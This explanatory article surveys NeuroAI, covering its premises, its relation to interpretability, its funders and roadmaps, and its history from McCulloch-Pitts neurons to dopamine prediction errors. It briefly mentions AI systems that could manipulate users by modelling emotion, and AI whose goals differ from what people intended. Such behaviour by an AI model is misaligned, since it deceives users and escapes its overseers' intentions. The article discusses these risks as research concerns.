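# NeuroAI as a research agenda and its relation to AI interpretability

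## The premise of NeuroAI and the terms it uses

NeuroAI is research that uses knowledge of brains to improve artificial intelligence (AI), and uses AI to find out how brains work. Twenty-seven neuroscientists and AI researchers stated the field's premise in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023, Nature Communications). They wrote that a better understanding of neural computation "will reveal fundamental ingredients of intelligence and ...".

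The circuits that turn sensation into movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Zador and colleagues argue that these circuits already contain the basics of intelligence: adaptability, flexibility, and the ability to draw general conclusions from few observations. Abstract thought evolved much later. They quote the AI pioneer Hans Moravec, who called it "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", which works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They infer that building machines with the perception and motor skill of animals would be most of the work towards general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. Neuroscience is well placed to contribute to the animal-level work, since laboratories already have large and growing datasets on rats, mice and monkeys. The focus on animals also explains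 why they propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the living animal's.

The argument depends mainly on the inference that abilities which evolved earlier are harder to engineer, and that inference is open to doubt. Abstract thought appeared late in animal evolution, but engineers need not work in the same order. An engineer who trains a language model on text starts from the written products of human thought, which were never available to evolution. Zador and colleagues acknowledged that language models could already hold surprisingly cogent conversations, but argued that such systems, with no grounding in real-world experience, still struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense. That judgement was about the models of 2022 and early 2023.

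The premise could hold even if animals are the wrong place to start. It requires that brains contain some useful ingredient that AI lacks, that neuroscientists identify it, and that it still work without the rest of the biology. The last condition is hard to meet. Zador and colleagues themselves say that one of the greatest challenges is working out which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI and which engineers can leave out.

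### Neurons, units and training

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, often thousands of them, across junctions called synapses. Each signal slightly raises the voltage across the cell's membrane (at an excitatory synapse) or slightly lowers it (at an inhibitory one). When the combined signals raise the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its fibre to the next neurons. A spike is all or nothing, so researchers can write a neuron's output as a string of 0s and 1s, and much of the information is in how often the 1s occur.

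Even very active neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second, according to Zador and colleagues, and typical rates in the cortex may be below one. Some synapses are also unreliable and transmit only one message in ten. Sparse firing saves energy, because a neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it spikes than when it is silent. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 5,000 years.

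An artificial unit keeps only the outline of all this. It multiplies each input *x* by a number, the weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One common choice of *f* returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit might have two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 2. Inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5, which is also the output. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output is 0. Each weight corresponds to a synapse, which is excitatory if the weight is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. Researchers usually liken the output, a single number, to a firing rate. An artificial neural network consists of many such units, commonly arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs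 to the next.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. To train a network, its builders start from random weights, feed in an example, and compute the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the output was. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and a program moves every weight a small step that way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples. The builders choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the network, but they don't choose the finished weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

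Networks learn representations. A representation is a pattern of activity by which a brain or a network carries information about something. If pictures of cats produce one pattern in a layer and pictures of dogs another, the layer represents the difference, and an observer who saw only the activity could tell which animal was in the picture. Many neurons usually carry the information jointly, which neuroscientists call a population code. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things; neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and AI researchers call it polysemanticity. Information can also be present without having any effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information an observer can decode from a system's activity and information the system itself uses.

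### Three claims under one name

NeuroAI has no agreed definition. Zador's 2024 essay *NeuroAI*, published in The Transmitter, describes two research programmes, one that uses artificial networks as models of the brain and one that uses neuroscience to build better AI. Zador excludes AI used as a laboratory tool, such as the program DeepLabCut, which tracks animals' movements, because he considers this no different from using AI in any other science. Neuronline, a Society for Neuroscience website, includes such tools. Other researchers also want a shared set of methods. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that people who study brains and people who study artificial networks face the same problem of explaining how mechanisms spread over many neurons produce complex behaviour.

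The term "NeuroAI" covers three claims: that neuroscience improves AI, that artificial networks explain brains, and that the same methods can explain both. Each could be true while the others are false, and they require different evidence.

Whether neuroscience improves AI is an engineering question. Historical cases are evidence that it does when the record shows that a designer took an idea from brain research and probably would not have found it otherwise. A controlled experiment provides better evidence by comparing two versions of a system, one with the borrowed idea and one without, built with the same data and computing power. A resemblance between a successful system and a brain is weak evidence, because designers can arrive at the same solution without drawing on neuroscience.

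Artificial networks could explain brains without helping engineers, who already have the networks. The argument for using them this way is that building a working network turns a vague hypothesis about neural computation into one precise enough to be proved wrong. The Transmitter essay cites the physicist Richard Feynman's dictum "That which I cannot create, I do not understand". Such models are usually tested on their predictions. A model of the visual cortex, for example, should predict how neurons there respond to images not used to fit it. But good prediction is not sufficient, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) makes this point about models trained on neural data, whose accuracy alone does not guarantee that they reflect how the brain works. Hu and colleagues accordingly treat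 a mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis about the world outside it. Confirming that hypothesis requires independent evidence, which for a claim about brains would mean new recordings or interventions on the brain itself.

The claim about methods requires less similarity between the two systems, because one tool can work on systems that compute quite differently. Researchers can test the claim by applying a method to a system whose workings are already known and seeing whether it recovers them, or by taking a method from one field to the other and checking whether interventions confirm its findings. One method that has already moved between the fields is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a pattern of activity as a sum of a few components. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how a Harvard team used a related method to split the responses of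 dopamine neurons into two parts, one for the value of a stimulus and one for its salience, meaning how much it stands out. Ba asks whether components of this kind are the true ones, but leaves the question open.

### Interpretability as a neuroscience of artificial networks

On the AI side, such methods belong to interpretability. Barez and colleagues define it as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave as it does, which takes more than observing its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network has learned. In their account, it must examine the network's internals, such as its units, weights or patterns of activity, and it must support causal claims by intervening, for instance by switching off a component and recording what changes. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information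 out of a network's activity, does not qualify by itself. It can become part of a mechanistic study once the researcher alters the activity the probe identified and tests whether the network's behaviour changes.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". He et al. characterise the field by its working assumptions: that the basic unit of analysis is the feature, a meaningful property that the network represents; that the weights connect features into circuits that carry out computations; and that the same features and circuits appear in different models. Any of these assumptions could be false for a given network.

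Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) report in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that some leading practitioners have described interpretability work as the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". The comparison rests on how networks come about. Ordinary software has an author who can explain the source code. A trained network, like a brain, is the product of a long process of selection or adjustment that favoured performance over transparency, and its behaviour comes from the joint activity of millions or billions of parts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic say they take inspiration from neuroscience in trying to build "a kind of AI microscope".

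Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped shape mechanistic interpretability, has offered a rival comparison. His note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the network's parameters are the program and its architecture is the machine that runs it. The two comparisons encourage different hopes, because someone who takes apart a compiled program expects to find an exact procedure, while a neuroscientist expects partial descriptions at several scales and has to decide which of them answers the question at hand.

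### Marr's levels

Many neuroscientists make that decision using a scheme from David Marr, who distinguished three questions about any information-processing system: what problem it solves, what algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry out the algorithm. A supermarket cash register, the example that He and colleagues use, shows why each question needs its own answer. The register adds numbers, such as 89 and 12 to get 101. It may work in decimal, starting with the last column (9 + 2 = 11, write 1 and carry 1), or in binary, where the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. Either procedure can run on gears or on silicon. Someone could therefore know that the machine adds but not which procedure it follows, or could list its gears without learning what the machine is for.

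The same paper uses a language model's grammar as a parallel case. The last column shows what a claim at each level would look like.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does it solve? | Addition | It completes sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, on what representation? | Column by column with carrying, in decimal or binary | It locates the subject, identifies its number, then picks the matching verb form |
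| Implementation | In what parts? | Gears or silicon | A particular set of units encodes the subject's number |

An answer at one level narrows the possible answers at the others. For example, knowing the task and the hardware rules out some algorithms. Studying only the implementation has worked poorly in biology. Biologists mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. He et al. (2024) judged that interpretability research had concentrated on implementation, with some work on algorithms and relatively little on the computational level.

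Proposals within NeuroAI also fall at different levels. Mineault and colleagues place attempts to infer the brain's goals at the computational level, digital twins of sensory systems (models trained on recordings to reproduce how a brain area responds) at the algorithmic level, and biophysically detailed simulation of a whole brain at the implementation level. They expect such a simulation to be many years away and to waste computing power. But they also warn against relying on the upper levels alone, since nobody can say in advance which biological details matter.

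### Access to brains and to artificial networks

Olah once wrote of being struck by "how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's", and the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives the reasons. A researcher can record how every unit in an artificial neural network responds to millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same, unchanged units. Nothing comparable exists for mammals. When Mineault and colleagues surveyed the field, nearly complete recordings of single neurons existed only for *C. elegans* and zebrafish, and the largest recordings in mice had reached about a million neurons at once. Cortical neurons are also noisy, so many of neuroscience's statistical methods are used to extract a signal from a few unreliable trials. A connectome maps which neurons connect to which, but as Olah points out, it doesn't show how strong the connections are or whether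 they excite or inhibit, while an artificial network's weights show both.

Causes are also easier to establish in an artificial network. A unit that responds to pictures of dog heads may actually be detecting an ear, fur, or something in the background that often accompanies dogs. Researchers can start with an image of random noise and adjust it step by step until the unit responds strongly; whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the response. They can also silence any unit, edit a single weight, or copy activity from one input into the processing of another. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light (optogenetics), but they have only limited means of reshaping a circuit's activity. Laboratories everywhere can also study the same artificial network. Olah and collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a car detector,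 whereas a neuron in a mouse can no longer be studied once the mouse dies. Mineault and colleagues call AI interpretability "in a sense, an ideal neuroscience".

Two of these advantages have limits that the 2021 essay did not discuss at length. Olah compared the roughly 150 million neurons of the primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct units for early vision in InceptionV1, which reuses the same weights at every position in the image. One person can look at 1,000 units, but Barez and colleagues consider manual inspection impractical at the size of current models. They add that investigating internal mechanisms requires access to a model's activations, which people outside the company that runs it often do not have.

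Brains offer clues to their workings that artificial networks mostly lack. Neurons with similar tuning tend to lie close together in the cortex, so a neuron's position hints at its function. In a standard layer of an artificial network, one could shuffle the units along with their connections without changing what the network computes. Mineault and colleagues also cite work suggesting that representations are more entangled in artificial networks than in brains, although specialised modules do sometimes form in training. Many brain circuits feed back on themselves, which lets researchers analyse them as dynamical systems, an approach that does not naturally suit the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Evolution has also conserved much of the nervous system across species, so comparing a fish with a mouse can help to show which parts of a circuit are essential. Conventional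 artificial networks have no true inheritance and no development in the biological sense, so this comparative method would need substantial changes before it could apply to them.

In 2026, Olah asked the audience at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, to help study language models. He argued that the models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who cannot understand them will probably not understand brains either. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist who was there accepts this argument but thinks the talk went over badly. The neuroscientist writes that those who wanted to study intelligent systems of any kind have mostly moved to AI, and that those who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals.

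## The organisations, funders and published roadmaps

In 2020 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute on Long Island, held a conference called From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems. The 2023 paper that stated NeuroAI's premise grew out of that meeting, and its first author, Anthony Zador, works at the laboratory. Zador and his co-authors called for researchers trained in both neuroscience and engineering, a shared computing platform for developing and testing virtual animals, and basic research on how neurons compute.

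The organisations that now support NeuroAI share data, tools and a fair number of people, but they have different goals. Intelligence agencies want better software, health institutes want treatments, and many neuroscientists simply want to know how brains work.

### The public agencies

One of the largest programmes, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), is older than the conference. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set it up to improve machine learning by working out the algorithms of the cortex. The BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also sponsored it, and more than 150 scientists took part. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the project mapped visual areas of a mouse's brain in unprecedented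 detail, and Andreas Tolias, one of its leaders, built a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. A team member quoted in the trade magazine Lab Manager likened the result to a map of a "grain of sand" and hoped to compare the wiring of a healthy mouse with that of a mouse model of disease.

The BRAIN Initiative held a two-day NeuroAI workshop in November 2024 that drew nearly 2,000 attendees. The sponsors were the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Kavli Foundation, the Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute at Johns Hopkins and Yale's Wu Tsai Institute. The programme book, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024* (2024), defines the field "expansively" and includes AI tools for analysing brain recordings. Zador, who excludes such tools from NeuroAI, gave the opening keynote. The organisers encouraged participants to avoid semantic and terminological debates,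 apparently because they expected disagreement over the definition.

Much of the workshop concerned neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware that imitates the structure and activity of neurons, usually to save energy. The agency's own interest was medical. *Bridging Brains and AI*, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's account of the meeting, describes a realistic, predictive model of the human brain as the hoped-for outcome and calls cracking the brain's "source code" critical for human brain health. It also says that NeuroAI is in its infancy and still needs data.

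In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic science in the United States, convened about seventy researchers and programme managers for a workshop. A congressional briefing on NeuroAI followed in September. The workshop produced two papers, both with the main title *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) published the longer one, a report, in January. It covers embodiment, language, robotics, learning and neuromorphic engineering. Its appendices contain personal statements from participants and two lists of the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, one by students and postdocs. The report's questions range from how to certify a robot as safe to whether NeuroAI could help train schoolteachers. For research too big for one laboratory, it suggests learning from CERN and the Webb telescope.

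In the January report, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. But they also write that language models trained only on text seem to have an internal model of the world, and that not everyone agrees about this. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) take a firmer position in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a shorter paper dated April. They say that current AI has three gaps (acting in the physical world, learning after training, and using energy and data efficiently), and that scaling up today's designs is unlikely to close them.

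These documents come from overlapping groups of people, so agreement between the NIH and NSF documents is weaker evidence of a wider consensus than it looks. The NIH workshop had a scientific planning committee of five: Zador, Doris Tsao, Gina Adam, Blake Richards and Brad Aimone. All except Tsao co-wrote the April paper. Terrence Sejnowski, who also co-wrote it, moderated the workshop's panel of funders.

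### The April 2026 roadmap

The April paper sets goals for the next five, ten and twenty years. Digital twins come first because the authors want to use them as a testbed for everything else.

| Area | Within 5 years | By 10 years | By 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins | A coarse-grained mouse brain of about 70 million neurons | A primate brain, based on its connectome | A working human brain, including the peripheral nervous system |
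| Physical action | Robots that keep adjusting to new objects and terrain, with protective reflexes | Fleets of robots that pool their experience; a standard layered operating system | Robots that work with people in unstructured surroundings |
| Learning | Several memory systems running at different speeds; shared tests of continual learning | Systems that track their own uncertainty; structured starting points instead of random weights | Systems that organise themselves from genome-like programs |
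| Efficiency | Community chip projects; phone AI chips reused in robots and prosthetics | Three-dimensional chips that combine sensors, memory and computing | An AI supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt |

The roadmap's "twins" start from a connectome, whereas Tolias used the word for a model trained to reproduce recorded activity. The precedent for the roadmap's twins is the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped its whole brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and early simulations based on the map have produced plausible patterns of movement. Zador and colleagues add that a connectome cannot produce behaviour by itself, so each twin will also need an accurate model of the animal's body.

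A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many as a mouse's. A "coarse-grained" twin can leave out a great deal, but the roadmap does not specify what it must get right to count as finished. A coarse simulation of 70 million simplified neurons might well run within five years, but that would not show that it behaves like a mouse or can teach engineers anything.

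The authors say that five-year forecasts in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic and ten- to twenty-year forecasts too cautious. They cite the Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative, which in their view both beat their long-term goals. The European Union's Human Brain Project is a closer but less encouraging precedent. It began in 2013 with hopes of simulating a whole human brain within about ten years, and ended in 2023 without having done so. Unlike a sequenced genome, a simulated brain is not a clearly defined end product.

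The paper's practical requests are more specific versions of those made in 2023. Fellowships would place scientists trained in AI in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years. Academic chip designers would get an open-source memory interface and a successor to MOSIS, a service that gave universities affordable access to chip fabrication from the 1980s to the 2010s. Companies would pass on computing clusters they no longer need. Zador and colleagues defend these requests partly by arguing that industry has every incentive to refine the present design of AI but little incentive to look for another. That may be true, but most of the people making this argument work at universities that would receive the money.

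### Universities and private funders

Several universities have built institutes around the overlap of neuroscience and AI. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which began with a $500 million gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, studies natural and artificial intelligence together. In May 2026 it made an agreement with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Columbia leads an NSF institute for artificial and natural intelligence. Researchers also work on NeuroAI at Oxford and through IVADO, an AI consortium in Montreal.

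Private donors can be more specific about what they want. The Amaranth Foundation backed *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, which looks to the brain for ways to make AI safer and only secondarily to make it more capable. Tolias's Enigma Project, at Stanford, records brain activity on a large scale to train models of the brain. E11 Bio, a non-profit, develops cheaper methods of mapping connectomes, which the April roadmap's twins would need. The Astera Institute, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has supported work on brain-inspired general AI.

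### Stanford's model of the human brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are funding the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to disclose the budget.

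Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten campaigns, each adding a domain of mental function. The project will use two kinds of scanner because neither measures both the location and the timing of brain activity well. A 7-tesla functional MRI machine measures blood oxygen and flow, which locates activity to about a millimetre, but it is slow. A wearable helmet picks up the tiny magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents, which lets it follow activity by the millisecond but locate it only poorly. In the first campaign, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They do this under one scanner and then the other, so the model has to combine location and timing data from separate sessions.

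The institute's boldest proposal is its super-resolution hypothesis, that a model made to match both kinds of scan as well as people's behaviour will reconstruct brain activity in finer detail than either scanner recorded. The institute proposes that this detail would rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of firing among them could produce the same scan. The extra constraints might rule out many of these patterns or very few. The institute plans to test its models on conditions left out of training, on other groups' datasets and against simpler models. These are sensible tests of prediction, but they cannot confirm detail finer than the scanners record. To confirm it, the team would have to compare the model with recordings from inside the brain, such as those surgeons make in some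 patients with epilepsy.

The Transmitter reported open questions about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Nine days after the launch, the team was still waiting for the ethics approval it needs to recruit participants, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*. Daniel Yamins, a professor of psychology and computer science who works on the project, described the eventual medical use to Chan as finding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. The institute calls clinical research a longer-term aim. In the nearer term, it promises a model that other scientists can test, with data, code and models freely available to researchers.

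Meta, Neuralink and others have also released or begun building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026. According to Mesa (2026), *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, tens of millions of dollars are at stake in total. The teams are betting that, as with language models, more data will keep making the models better. Neuroscientists disagree about what such success would mean. In a November 2026 exchange in The Journal of Neuroscience, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too. Brunton co-wrote the April roadmap, and Mineault led the 2024 roadmap on safety.

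### BRAIN Initiative funding in 2026

The private money is arriving while the main public source, the BRAIN Initiative, looks insecure. Congress funds the initiative in two parts: a base budget that comes each year through ten NIH institutes, and a supplement from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year until 2026. The table's figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and its 2026 figures come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

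| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023, the supplement rose by $298 million and Congress cut the base by $238 million. The total reached its highest level so far, but when the supplement shrank the following year, the base stayed the same. The recovery in 2026 came almost entirely from a scheduled rise in the supplement. The supplement has now ended, so if the base stays at $234 million, the programme will lose 45 per cent of its budget in fiscal 2027.

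In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the BRAIN Initiative for the coming year, as The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported. That equals the 2022 base, so they were in effect asking Congress to reverse the 2023 cut. According to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the 2027 spending bill contains no direct Cures Act money. By early September both chambers had passed a stopgap measure to fund the government until 11 December, according to the Academy for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research's *Academy Update* (2026).

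The uncertainty also affects individual laboratories. On 31 August NIH announced a new BRAIN Initiative grant, the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, worth around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who must coordinate closely and share their work. Applicants had 38 days. *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (Borrell, 2026) quotes a former recipient as saying, "A month is crazy." A short deadline favours existing teams, but the field's advocates want neuroscientists and engineers to form new ones. Mineault, who attended the initiative's August meeting in Washington, described the mood as "febrile" in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), and listed fluctuating funding and the rapid advance of AI in science among several shocks.

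None of this funding is specifically for NeuroAI. The BRAIN Initiative's priority large projects are atlases of brain cells, maps of connections, tools for reaching particular cell types, and the study of how brains control behaviour. NeuroAI depends on the programme mostly for data, so a cut would slow work on digital twins and models even if no official had decided against NeuroAI.

### Who wants what, and where interpretability comes in

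The coalition's members fall into four groups by aim, with some overlap. The main purpose of the April roadmap is better AI, which was also IARPA's reason for funding MICrONS. Amaranth's roadmap puts safer AI first. The Kempner Institute and Columbia's institute want to understand intelligence in both brains and machines. NIH's purpose is medical, and Stanford's project offers scientific understanding first and treatments later.

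These groups can all use the same dataset, but the best model for one may be of little use to another. An engineer who has found a useful principle can discard most of the biology, but a doctor choosing a drug needs the chemistry and a model that is right about the particular patient. One lesson in Mineault's retrospective, written a dozen years into "big data" neuroscience, is that turning such research into treatments is still hard.

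"Safety" also means different things in different documents. In the April roadmap, it mainly concerns machines that move: robots with withdrawal reflexes, controllers whose lower levels have mathematical guarantees, and rules for certifying systems that keep learning. The paper's short passage on ethics adds the risk that systems designed to model emotion could manipulate their users. Amaranth's roadmap covers the risks of advanced AI in general, including systems whose goals differ from what people intended.

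That difference partly explains where interpretability appears. It is a substantial part of the Amaranth roadmap. The programme book for the NIH workshop lists "metrics and benchmarks for interpreting NeuroAI models" among resources, and one session covered how to compare brains with networks without tailoring the models to a particular method of comparison. The January report from the NSF workshop includes a question about AI alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the goals people intend, but it concerns whether research on human cognitive biases could help. The April roadmap has no interpretability goal at any of its three horizons.

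The omission is understandable, since the roadmap is about replacing today's designs, while interpretability researchers mostly study them. But it leaves some of the roadmap's own claims untested. Zador and colleagues write, for example, that when a language model invents facts it does so "with no internal signal that anything is wrong". A researcher with access to the model's activations could check this with a probe. Stanford's plan has a similar gap. The institute hopes to use its model to "reverse engineer fundamental principles" of neural circuits, but its five published steps (design, measure, model, validate, refine) do not include examining how the trained model produces its predictions.

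## The historical record: what neuroscience gave AI, and how claims about AI's limits have fared

The case for funding NeuroAI rests partly on history. Zador and colleagues open their April 2026 roadmap by writing that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". If brain research produced those advances, funding more of it seems sensible. But a successful system can resemble a brain even if brain research didn't contribute to it, and the order of events often shows whether it did. The roadmap's main examples differ considerably in how much neuroscience contributed to them.

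### The artificial neuron

By the early 1940s physiologists knew that a neuron's firing is all or nothing. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that such a cell can act as a logic gate. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 1, the same unit computes OR. Two years later John von Neumann wrote a report setting out the design of EDVAC, an early computer. According to Zador's essay in The Transmitter, he cited only the McCulloch-Pitts paper and devoted a chapter to whether the machine was brain-like enough.

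McCulloch and Pitts's units could compute, but they did not learn from data. Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that learning and memory reside in the synapses, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that adjusted its connections in response to data. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert exposed the limits of single-layer perceptrons in 1969, and interest in neural networks collapsed for years. Training a neural network still means adjusting its connections.

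AI clearly borrowed from neuroscience here, since McCulloch and Pitts set out to model neurons, but the ideas it took were fairly simple and it had them by 1958. Training a network with many layers also requires a way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Engineers do this with backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus. Neuroscientists still do not know how brains solve the same problem.

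### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. In 1959 they described simple cells, each of which responds to light in one small area of the visual field, called its receptive field. They later described complex cells, which tolerate some change in a pattern's position. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modeled a layered artificial network, the neocognitron, on these two cell types. In 1989 Yann LeCun and collaborators used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision once computers were powerful enough and datasets large enough.

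A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position in an image. Suppose an image of 100 by 100 pixels feeds a layer with one unit per pixel. Connecting every unit to every pixel would take 100 million weights. If each unit connects only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the layer needs 250,000. If all the units also share one set of weights, it needs 25.

Hubel and Wiesel's findings support the use of small patches but not weight sharing. The receptive fields they reported in 1959 were 4 to 10 degrees across, some symmetrical and others lopsided. Fukushima made the fields within a layer shifted copies of one another, which contradicted the data but was extremely useful. AI did benefit from neuroscience, but some of the largest gains in efficiency came from ignoring the biology.

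Decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and the wide use of convolutional networks. Zador and colleagues (2023) suggest that this might be because few neuroscientists trained with AI in mind. The shortage of computing power and data explains the delay at least as well.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward and penalty, began in psychology. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and concluded that animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant results. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue together with the old one. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, apparently because the outcome no longer surprised them. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, write that this effect, known as blocking,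 cemented the view that learning depends on errors in prediction.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put that view into an equation in 1972, but their model treated each trial as a single event and had no notion of time within it. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which makes and corrects predictions from moment to moment. Its error term is:

*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t*+1) − *V*(*t*)

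Here *r*(*t*) is the reward received now, *V*(*t*) is the total future reward the learner expected at this step, and *V*(*t*+1) is what it expects at the next. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive *δ* means that things are going better than expected. The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction *α* of the way towards the new one:

*V*(*t*), new = *V*(*t*) + *α* · *δ*(*t*)

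Suppose a tone sounds without warning, juice worth 1 arrives before the next time step, and nothing follows. Let *γ* be 0.9 and *α* be 0.5. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The update raises the value of the tone from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the tone raises expected reward from 0 to 0.5, so the error at its onset is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The juice, now half expected, produces an error of 0.5. With more trials, the error moves from the juice to the tone.

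| Trial | Value of tone at start | Error when tone sounds | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | +0.675 | +0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | +0.9 | −1 |

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains the intuition that a sudden but predictable rise in value means the earlier moments were undervalued. Temporal difference learning can therefore learn from changes in its own estimates and connect events far apart in time.

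In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys followed almost exactly this pattern. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when the reward didn't arrive. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a later task with several steps, the firing of monkey dopamine neurons matched the size of the error as well as its sign. A group led by Elizabeth Steinberg found causal evidence in rats. When they used light to activate dopamine neurons under conditions that should have caused blocking, the rats still learned about the new cue.

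Some findings about dopamine do not fit the model. Dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully predicts. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and dopamine also supports learning when there is no reward. Theorists have accommodated some of these findings by modifying the model, but Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve it significantly or to abandon it.

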